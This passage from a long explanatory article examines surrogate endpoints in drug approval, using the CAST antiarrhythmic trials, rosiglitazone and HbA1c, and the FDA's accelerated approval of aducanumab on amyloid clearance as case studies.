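| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
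| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Death from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

According to the breakdown in DeMets and Friedman, 56 of the 63 people counted on the drugs and 25 of the 26 on placebo died. Doctors resuscitated the other eight after a cardiac arrest. Summaries such as the one in NEJM Journal Watch describe all 63 and 26 as deaths, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate by either count. There was one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated, according to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*.

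### Why doctors had not noticed

The two groups had about the same rates of non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure, angina, new heart attacks, and the need for a pacemaker or bypass surgery. Doctors would therefore have seen no warning at routine check-ups. A doctor who treated 21 patients with these drugs for ten months would have seen about one extra death or cardiac arrest. Because these patients were already at risk of sudden death, the doctor would have had little reason to blame the drug.

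Doctors knew that antiarrhythmic drugs could make an arrhythmia worse. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 university cardiologists, 98 percent had seen this happen in their patients. But they expected little danger in patients like those in CAST. Pratt and Moye note that the manufacturers' databases, which covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, showed no sign of an effect this serious. Without a comparable untreated group, it is hard to tell deaths caused by the drugs from deaths caused by heart disease.

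Without CAST, doctors would have had a reassuring pilot study, reassuring company data and recordings showing that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. They would most likely have kept prescribing the drugs, and might have treated any remaining doubts about a placebo trial as settled.

### CAST-II and moricizine

The board let the third drug, moricizine, continue. It suppressed extra beats less well than the other two, so fewer patients had received it. Few patients in the moricizine comparison had died so far, and deaths were slightly less common on the drug than on placebo. The investigators redesigned the trial as CAST-II, enrolling patients with weaker hearts and sooner after a heart attack. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they wanted to study people more likely to have serious arrhythmias.

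They also added a placebo group to the two-week run-in. In the first trial, deaths during the run-in had seemed higher than expected, but every patient was on a drug, so there was no comparison group. Among the 1,325 patients in the new run-in, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest on moricizine, compared with three in the control group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be chance. In July 1991, the board recommended stopping the trial because moricizine was dangerous at the start and had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a benefit later.

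By then the FDA had approved moricizine for life-threatening arrhythmias, using the same surrogate. The Pink Sheet's *DuPont's Ethmozine Approved for Treating Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reports that extra beats fell by at least 70 percent in about 66 percent of patients on the drug and 37 percent of patients on placebo. Extra beats evidently vary a lot without treatment, so some of the patients counted as responders in CAST's first run-in may have improved on their own.

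*Mortality following ventricular arrhythmia suppression by encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Epstein, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1993) later combined the results for all three drugs, as originally planned. A year after randomisation, 90 percent of patients taking one of the drugs were alive, compared with 95 percent of those on placebo.

### What killed the patients?

The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown, but the trial produced some clues. Doctors had thought that drug-induced arrhythmia occurred mainly early in treatment, but Pratt and Moye report that the excess deaths occurred throughout the ten months. The two groups had similar numbers of new heart attacks, yet 11 patients on the drugs died of a heart attack with shock (a collapse of the circulation), compared with 3 on placebo. The drugs seem to have made heart attacks more lethal but not more frequent.

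One explanation is that the drugs did little harm until part of the heart ran short of blood. All three block the sodium channels that help electrical signals spread through heart muscle. Maloney suggested in 1989 that such a drug might make it easier for a chaotic, fatal rhythm to start when blood is short. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* also attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarred muscle, and notes that only 19 percent of CAST patients had had a procedure to widen a coronary artery and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery. Encainide and flecainide can also weaken the heart's contractions, which could explain the deaths from shock.

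This account fits the pattern of deaths, but CAST was not designed to test it. Moricizine did its clearest harm within two weeks, so the three drugs may not all have killed in the same way. The drugs most likely had a harmful effect that bypassed the surrogate, one of the failures that Fleming and DeMets described. The extra beats may also have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would have done little good even with a harmless drug.

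How these drugs caused deaths matters for deciding who can still take them. In April 1989 the FDA restricted encainide and flecainide to life-threatening arrhythmias, and in September 1991 Bristol-Myers announced that it would stop selling encainide (*Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Flecainide stayed on the market. The FDA later approved it for some upper-chamber arrhythmias in people without structural heart disease, who lack the damage that probably made it deadly in CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST too broadly by avoiding the drug in many kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

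### How many people died?

Estimates of the total run from a few thousand deaths to tens of thousands a year, and none is reliable. The lower figure, up to 3,000 deaths among patients with non-life-threatening arrhythmias, comes from Representative Ted Weiss, who chaired the 1991 hearing. It rested on an informal survey of cardiologists, who could not reliably tell which of their patients the drugs had killed.

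At the other extreme, *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States, and says the drugs killed more Americans each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Thomas Moore's earlier book *Deadly Medicine* made a similar comparison, but put the toll at more than 50,000 over two years. That is roughly 25,000 a year, well below American combat deaths in the war.

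The estimates vary so widely partly because nobody knows what share of users faced the added risk found in CAST, since many had different conditions from the trial's patients. In the 1989 results, the drugs added about 4.6 deaths per 100 patients over ten months. By a rough calculation, if all 200,000 users had faced that added risk, the drugs would have caused about 9,000 deaths in that time. If only a quarter had, they would have caused about 2,300. Encainide and flecainide alone could hardly have caused tens of thousands of deaths a year, so the highest estimates must include older antiarrhythmic drugs, whose effect on survival no trial like CAST had measured.

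Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested Moore's claim against national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, without slowing as sales of the two drugs rose or speeding up when sales collapsed after CAST. They concluded that the data easily ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But total sales of this broad class of antiarrhythmics fell slightly in the two years before CAST, so the new drugs were largely replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the death rate. A smaller number of extra deaths could also have gone undetected, since 3,000 a year would have added only about 1 per 100,000 people to a coronary death rate of about 110.

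## What did rosiglitazone show about blood glucose as a measure of benefit?

Blood glucose is a much better surrogate than extra heartbeats, because randomised trials have shown that lowering it prevents some of the damage diabetes causes. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowered blood glucose. It also caused heart failure and may have caused heart attacks, and no glucose measurement could have revealed either.

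### What HbA1c predicts

Researchers usually measure glucose control by haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. Blood glucose changes with every meal, but HbA1c reflects its weighted average over the previous two to three months, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023). The guidance recommends that most companies measure the change in HbA1c after six months of treatment, so the main trials of a diabetes drug can be short.

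Two large trials support this surrogate. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, published in 1993, found that intensive glucose lowering reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in people with type 1 diabetes. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study found a similar result in type 2 diabetes in 1998. This damage comes from harm to small blood vessels. The FDA therefore treats HbA1c as a validated surrogate for small-vessel disease.

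Heart attacks and most strokes involve larger vessels, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes. High glucose is also associated with a higher risk of these events, so it was reasonable to hope that lowering it would prevent them. Long-term follow-up of the type 1 patients did find fewer of them. But in a background paper for its advisers, the FDA (2018) listed warnings about cardiovascular harm from drugs for type 2 diabetes. In 1970, researchers reported that patients who took the glucose-lowering drug tolbutamide for five to eight years died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients treated with diet alone. In 2005, a pooled analysis of trials of another drug, muraglitazar, found deaths, heart attacks or strokes in 1.5 percent of patients taking it and 0.7 percent of controls.

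A more direct test came in 2008 from the ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes). Its investigators randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes to an HbA1c target of either 6 percent or less (intensive) or 7 to 7.9 percent (standard). In the intensive group, 352 patients had a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke or a cardiovascular death, compared with 371 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 257 patients in the intensive group died from any cause, compared with 203 in the standard group, a 22 percent higher death rate (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 46 percent).

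This result comes close to the surrogate paradox, but it does not prove that a low HbA1c is itself dangerous, because ACCORD compared two treatment strategies. The harm may have come from the drugs that patients took to reach the lower target, or from episodes of very low blood sugar, which HbA1c does not show because it reflects an average over several months.

### Approval and the 2007 meta-analysis

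In 1999 the FDA gave rosiglitazone regular approval because it lowered glucose, so GSK did not have to run a confirmatory trial. European regulators rejected the drug as a first treatment, mainly because they were unsure about its effect on the heart, but approved it in 2000 for use with other drugs. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, they also asked for a long-term trial of cardiovascular outcomes.

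According to the FDA, companies before 2008 typically assessed heart risk from a small number of events in fairly short trials of low-risk patients. Such trials have little chance of detecting an increase in heart attacks. If 0.6 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises that rate by 43 percent, then by the standard formula researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

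No single trial of rosiglitazone was nearly that large, so Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and Kathy Wolski combined 42 of them in a meta-analysis published in May 2007. Annual sales of the drug had by then reached about $3.3 billion. They found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). Because heart attacks were rare in these trials, this means the risk was about 43 percent higher on rosiglitazone than in the control groups. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), an interval that just includes no effect.

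In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market.

The result was fragile because it rested on 158 heart attacks among nearly 28,000 patients. Nissen and Wolski did not have individual patients' data, so they could not account for when each event happened. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, reanalysed the trials and showed how much the result depended on which of several reasonable statistical choices were made.

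One choice was which comparisons to include. In some trials, the two groups differed in their other diabetes drugs as well as in rosiglitazone. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which the other drugs were the same, the estimated risk was higher, and even the increase in cardiovascular deaths became statistically significant. Another choice was how to handle trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Calculating an odds ratio for these trials would mean dividing by zero, but leaving them out discards some evidence that the risk is low. When the researchers included them by using differences in risk instead, neither increase was significant. Almost all of their estimates still pointed towards harm.

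Patients who dropped out may also have distorted the comparison. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In 66 percent of them, the dropout rate was higher among control patients than among rosiglitazone patients. If researchers followed the control patients for less time, they could have missed more heart attacks in that group, which would make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

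### Why the crude rates pointed the other way

Critics noticed that rosiglitazone looks slightly protective if you add up all the patients in the 42 trials. That gives 86 heart attacks among 15,556 people on the drug (0.55 percent) and 72 among 12,277 controls (0.59 percent).

Both results are arithmetically correct. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, trace the reversal to unequal group sizes. Many trials had several rosiglitazone groups, which Nissen and Wolski merged, so these trials had far more patients on the drug than on control. Many of the same trials were short and recorded few heart attacks, while a large trial with many events contributed heavily to the control total.

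Two invented trials produce the same pattern:

| | On the drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 12 of 4,000 (0.30%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.20%) |
| Long trial | 15 of 1,000 (1.50%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.00%) |
| Simply added together | 27 of 5,000 (0.54%) | 12 of 2,000 (0.60%) |

In each trial the drug raises the risk of heart attack by half. Yet the combined rate is lower on the drug, because four-fifths of the patients who took it were in the short trial, where few people had time to have one, compared with only half of the controls. A meta-analysis avoids the error of pooling patients this way by comparing drug and control within each trial before averaging the results. The crude rates are therefore no evidence that rosiglitazone was safe, although the other objections to the meta-analysis remain.

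### RECORD and its re-examination

The trial that European regulators had requested, RECORD, could have settled the matter. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) describes 4,447 patients who were already taking an older drug, either metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and half added the other older drug. Over an average of five and a half years, 321 patients in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the other group were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes.

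RECORD's results for heart attack alone neither confirmed nor refuted the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event over time, was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and a 43 percent increase.

Heart failure, however, led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the comparison group, or about 2.6 extra cases for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. At five years the rosiglitazone group had the lower average HbA1c, so anyone choosing between the treatments on HbA1c would have preferred the one that doubled the rate of heart failure.

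RECORD had serious weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and the low number of events made the FDA's advisers suspect that the investigators had missed some. *Rosiglitazone (2010)*, an article in the BMJ, reports that an FDA advisory meeting in July 2010 heard a "damning analysis" of the trial.

In September 2010, American and European regulators announced their decisions on rosiglitazone on the same day. The European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending the drug because its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The FDA kept it available but, according to BioCentury's *U.S. restrictions, EU suspension for Avandia*, allowed new patients to take it only if other drugs had failed to control their glucose and they could not take pioglitazone, the other drug in its class. The FDA also ordered GSK to commission an independent review of RECORD.

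The Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out the review, and GSK funded it. For *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) searched the original records for possible events, and doctors who did not know which treatment each patient had received judged each event again. They counted 68 patients with heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 60 in the comparison group. The original investigators had counted 64 and 56, so the hazard ratio hardly changed.

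This makes it unlikely that biased classification explained RECORD's result. But RECORD was still an unblinded trial, and the review could not recover much of the missing follow-up. The reviewers judged they had enough information to classify 78 percent of the heart attacks but only 46 percent of the deaths.

The review nevertheless persuaded the FDA. In November 2013 it lifted the prescribing restrictions and said its concern was "considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). Two years later, the FDA (2015) ended the remaining special safety programme.

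GSK later gave outside researchers access to data on individual patients. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, analysed 33 trials with 21,156 patients. In 26 of 29 trials, they found more heart attacks than were in the summaries that earlier meta-analyses had used. Even so, their estimate of heart attack risk was lower than Nissen and Wolski's, and it fell further, to 1.09, when they added trials for which they had only summaries.

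The main estimates are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals. They are a mix of odds ratios, risk ratios and hazard ratios, and for each a value of 1 means no difference. Some of the analyses include the same trials.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | Not analysed |
| Four longer trials, 2007 | 1.42 (1.06–1.93) | 2.09 (1.52–2.88) |
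| RECORD, 2009 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 2.10 (1.35–3.27) |
| RECORD re-examined, 2013 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | Not re-examined |
| Patient-level data, 33 trials, 2020 | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) |

Researchers still disagree about whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. The estimates of relative risk are all above 1, but the later ones show only a small increase and are compatible with no effect. Researchers accept that the drug causes heart failure, and even the investigators in GSK's own trial regarded this as confirmed.

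### What the FDA demanded in 2008

After rosiglitazone and ACCORD, the FDA kept accepting HbA1c as evidence that a diabetes drug works, but in guidance issued in December 2008 it also asked for separate evidence that the drug does not harm the heart. This requirement applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not early trials had raised any concern.

The agency set two limits for the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk of cardiovascular events on the drug relative to the control treatment. Before approval, a company had to show that this upper end was below 1.8, ruling out an increase in risk of 80 percent or more. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The best estimate also had to be reassuring, so a drug with an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not pass merely because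 its upper limit was below 1.8.

What this demands of a company depends mainly on how many events its trials record. With two groups of equal size and $d$ events in total, the upper limit is roughly

$$\text{upper limit} \approx \text{hazard ratio} \times e^{3.92/\sqrt{d}}$$

A trial with 45 events can meet the 1.8 limit, and one with 224 can meet the 1.3 limit, if the estimated hazard ratio is exactly 1. But chance will often push the estimate above 1 for a harmless drug, so a company needs about 122 events for a 90 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the 1.3 limit. The investigators in SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide before its approval, planned for at least 122 events.

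Earlier applications had fallen far short of these numbers. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trial programme for saxagliptin, 38 in the one for liraglutide and 18 in the one for alogliptin. The later outcome trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621.

Rosiglitazone would have met the 1.3 limit on RECORD's figures. Mahaffey and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.95 for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death combined, with an upper limit of 1.17. Fewer strokes offset the slightly higher number of heart attacks, and heart failure, the clearest harm from rosiglitazone, counted only if it was fatal. Most of the later trials used the same combined outcome, so their main result would also have missed nonfatal heart failure.

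### What the outcome trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed outcome trials for eight drugs under the guidance. None of the drugs increased the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, and some reduced it.

The benefits differed by class of drug. The SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, had the widest effects. In 2015 the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial found that one of them, empagliflozin, reduced cardiovascular deaths but did not markedly reduce non-fatal heart attacks. Trials of this class also found fewer hospital admissions for heart failure and less kidney damage, according to the American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development*. GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone, reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in several trials, but two others found only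 that the drugs did no harm. The trials of two DPP-4 inhibitors, saxagliptin and alogliptin, found no such benefit.

All of these drugs had reached the market by lowering HbA1c, so doctors could not have used HbA1c to tell which of them would protect the heart. Glucose probably explains little of the difference in heart outcomes. Doctors in the outcome trials could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs in both groups, which would tend to even out glucose levels between the groups. The SGLT2 inhibitors also helped people with heart failure who did not have diabetes, and in 2020 the FDA approved one of them, dapagliflozin, for such patients.

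The trials also found harms. Patients taking saxagliptin were hospitalised for heart failure more often than those on placebo, and a trial programme found more amputations among patients taking the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin. Nissen had expected outcome trials to produce surprises, and he cited both findings in AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018).

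### The end of the requirement

In October 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 that the makers of every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk.

Supporters of the requirement argued that nothing could replace large randomised trials, and Nissen rejected insurance claims and other observational data as an alternative. Opponents pointed to the cost, and to eight trials in a row that had not shown the harm they were designed to detect. Some panel members wanted stronger trials before approval, with an outcome trial only for drugs that showed signs of harm. The evidence is weak for critics' claim that the requirement discouraged companies from developing new drugs. The FDA had approved thirteen new non-insulin diabetes drugs since 2008, and a paper by the American Diabetes Association rejected the claim, although it accepted that the trials added to drug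 costs.

The eight reassuring results are less decisive than they look, because companies knew they would have to run these trials and may have abandoned riskier drugs early. If the FDA had required outcome trials only after a warning sign, researchers might have taken much longer to learn that SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart.

The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020 and published a draft to replace it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft has no fixed limit on heart risk. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and at least 500 for two years. It also recommends that at least 600 of the patients taking the drug have cardiovascular disease, that at least 500 have chronic kidney disease, and that independent reviewers still judge possible heart events. According to RAPS's *FDA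 revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, Lisa Yanoff, who led the FDA's diabetes division, said the change would bring broader safety information.

The new approach will detect more kinds of harm than the old one, but it is less able to detect an increase in heart attacks and strokes. In RECORD, about 1.6 patients per 100 patient-years had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. At that rate, 4,000 patient-years on a drug and as many on a control treatment would yield about 125 events. That is just enough to test a drug against the old limit of 1.8, and about a fifth of what a company would want for the 1.3 limit. Companies may still run outcome trials, since proof of a heart benefit helps sell a drug, but they have less reason to if they doubt that their drug has one.

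In 2026 the FDA's website still listed the 2020 guidance as a draft.

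## Why was aducanumab approved for clearing amyloid, and does clearing amyloid help patients?

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The biotechnology company Biogen developed it and sold it as Aduhelm. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it judged that clearing amyloid was likely to slow patients' decline. Two large trials had already tested whether the drug slowed decline, and their results conflicted.

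### The amyloid hypothesis

According to the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Biogen employees, describes the proposed sequence. The brain makes more amyloid than it can clear, and the excess forms plaques between the nerve cells. The plaques trigger changes in a second protein, tau, which forms tangles, and nerve cells then die. The best evidence is genetic. In some families, people inherit a mutation in the gene for the protein from which amyloid is made, or in one of two related genes. Those who inherit the mutation and fall ill have more amyloid in their brains than relatives without it.

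Even if amyloid starts the disease, removing it later may not stop the damage. Plaque builds up over decades and levels off years before the more serious symptoms appear. The loss of memory and thinking correlates more closely with tau tangles than with plaque.

This timing makes amyloid an unusual surrogate. Extra heartbeats predicted which heart patients would die. But Chen and colleagues expect no correlation between changes in amyloid and changes in symptoms among untreated patients in an Alzheimer's trial, because their amyloid is hardly changing. The case for amyloid as a surrogate therefore depends on what happens to symptoms when a drug removes it.

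The anti-amyloid antibodies bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab all failed to slow decline in large trials. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis reply that these drugs barely reduced plaque, so the trials never tested whether removing it helps patients. Some trials also enrolled people with no amyloid in their brains. A 2021 meta-analysis of 14 trials concluded that lowering amyloid did not substantially improve cognition. Another group later corrected inconsistencies in the data, added newer trials and found a statistically significant benefit.

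### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab removed far more plaque than the earlier antibodies. In PRIME, an early trial in 197 patients, higher doses cleared more amyloid. The trial was too small to test the effect on symptoms, but patients on the highest dose declined less than the placebo group on two clinical scales. *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability* notes that two other memory and thinking tests showed no difference.

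Biogen then ran two larger trials with the same design, EMERGE (1,638 patients) and ENGAGE (1,647 patients), described in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022). The patients were 50 to 85 years old and had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and brain scans had confirmed that they had amyloid. The investigators randomly assigned them to receive a low dose, a high dose or a placebo by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

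The main outcome was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, including memory, judgment and personal care. Each area scores 0 for no impairment, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate or 3 for severe, so the total runs from 0 to 18. The investigators expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points in 18 months and planned the trials to detect a difference of 0.5 points.

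On 21 March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of roughly the first half of the patients had predicted that neither would succeed. The analysis combined the two trials, on the assumptions that the drug would work equally well in both and that it would work equally well for patients who joined early or late. Biogen then analysed the larger set of data collected by 21 March and found that both assumptions were wrong.

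*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points, compared with 1.74 on placebo. The difference was 0.39 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69), or 22 percent. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo, with an interval from 0.26 points better to 0.33 worse. By a rough calculation, the average benefit across the two trials was 0.18 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

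Biogen reported that the high dose reduced amyloid by 71 percent in EMERGE and 59 percent in ENGAGE. The patients in ENGAGE did not benefit from this reduction.

The drug also had a common side effect. Antibodies that clear amyloid can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors detect on MRI and call amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). In *Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities in 2 Phase 3 Studies Evaluating Aducanumab*, Salloway, Chalkias and colleagues found swelling in about 35 percent of patients on the high dose and 3 percent on placebo. About a quarter of the high-dose patients with swelling had symptoms. New microbleeds appeared in about 19 percent of patients on the high dose and 7 percent on placebo.

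ARIA could also have affected the results. A patient who learns that a scan shows swelling may guess that they are getting the drug, and CDR-SB depends on what patients and their families tell the clinician. The clinicians who rated patients did not see the scans, but patients could still guess which treatment they were getting.

Biogen mainly attributed the conflict to the dose. Partway through the trials, it raised the high-dose target for carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant, who made up about two-thirds of the patients. ENGAGE had enrolled faster, so fewer of its patients got the increase. Later analyses also found that a few patients with unusually rapid decline were in ENGAGE's high-dose group. Both explanations are plausible, but Biogen looked for them after seeing the results. The dose explanation also has to account for ENGAGE's low-dose group doing better than its high-dose group.

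### How the FDA changed the basis for approval

Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, shared some of the findings with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference in Philadelphia. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, as the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

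Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run". The FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed, and told colleagues in September 2019 that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. From about October, after raising their concerns, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group with Biogen.

Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and for nine months the FDA considered regular approval, which would rest on the clinical results. In November it consulted an advisory committee of outside experts. The FDA and Biogen wrote the committee's briefing document jointly, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs. The FDA's statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

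The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services later reviewed the decision. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) gives the committee's votes on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE alone provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
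| Is there strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA did not ask its advisory committee whether clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Dunn told the committee that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to regular approval. The agency had listed accelerated approval as an option in 2019 but seriously considered it only after that meeting. By 28 April it had told Biogen about the change. It did not consult the advisory committee or the internal council again.

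FDA officials were still divided three ways. The neuroscience office's clinical lead and the Office of Clinical Pharmacology thought the evidence was good enough for regular approval. Dunn and the two directors above the neuroscience office supported accelerated approval. The Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval. On 7 June the FDA granted accelerated approval, using amyloid reduction as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.

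### The argument over the surrogate

Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair on the day of the approval, in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. He wrote that substantial evidence showed the drug reduced plaque, and that this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In his view, the accelerated route allowed for the doubt left by the conflicting trials. He acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed this route.

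The FDA had two kinds of evidence linking plaque removal to slower decline. In EMERGE, patients who lost more plaque tended to decline less. Mid-stage trials of two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had also found large reductions in plaque and slower decline. The full results of those trials appeared in March and April 2021, after the advisory meeting.

Critics could cite the FDA's own 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, still in force, in which the agency found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The statistical reviewer objected that Biogen had designed the trials to test the effect on symptoms, so only the analysis of symptoms was valid. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, add that in 2021 nobody had evidence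 on whether, across trials, a drug's effect on amyloid predicted its effect on cognition.

The evidence from aducanumab was also selective. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which the treatment groups that lost more plaque also declined less. The analysis includes PRIME, EMERGE and the low-dose group in ENGAGE, but omits ENGAGE's high-dose group, whose results least fit the theory that clearing plaque slows decline.

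The critics had the stronger case on the evidence available in 2021. The FDA already had outcome data from more than 3,000 patients, and it turned to the surrogate because those data conflicted. The results for lecanemab and donanemab were a reason to think that clearing amyloid might help, but they came from smaller trials of other drugs.

Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest over the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

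### The inquiries and the end of aducanumab

An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, concluded that the agency's contacts with Biogen had gone beyond the norm "in some respects" but were appropriate, given the need for a treatment. It also concluded that the joint briefing document was a mistake, because offices within the FDA disagreed about the data.

The House committees were harsher and called the review process "rife with irregularities". Republicans did not contribute to the Democratic investigation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *House Releases 47-page Report on Adulhelm Approval Process* (2022). But the committees' report draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents, and the FDA's internal review supports several of its main findings.

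The inspector general also found gaps in the FDA's records, which documented only five meetings with Biogen in a year when the House committees counted at least 40. To see how unusual the case was, the inspector general's staff examined 24 accelerated approvals and found similar concerns about only two others. The staff had chosen ten of the 24 because people they interviewed were worried about them, so such problems are probably rarer among accelerated approvals as a whole.

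The Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new accelerated approval council must advise on an application. The FDA declined, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

Aducanumab sold very poorly, bringing Biogen $3 million in revenue in 2021. The FDA had approved it for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials covered only the early stages, and narrowed the label a month later. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and its planners had estimated that the drug could cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, $12 billion in a single year. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for it. In December 2021 Biogen announced that it would halve the price, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

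In 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given it until 2029 to complete. Without its results, it will probably remain unclear whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was closer to the truth.

### What lecanemab and donanemab added

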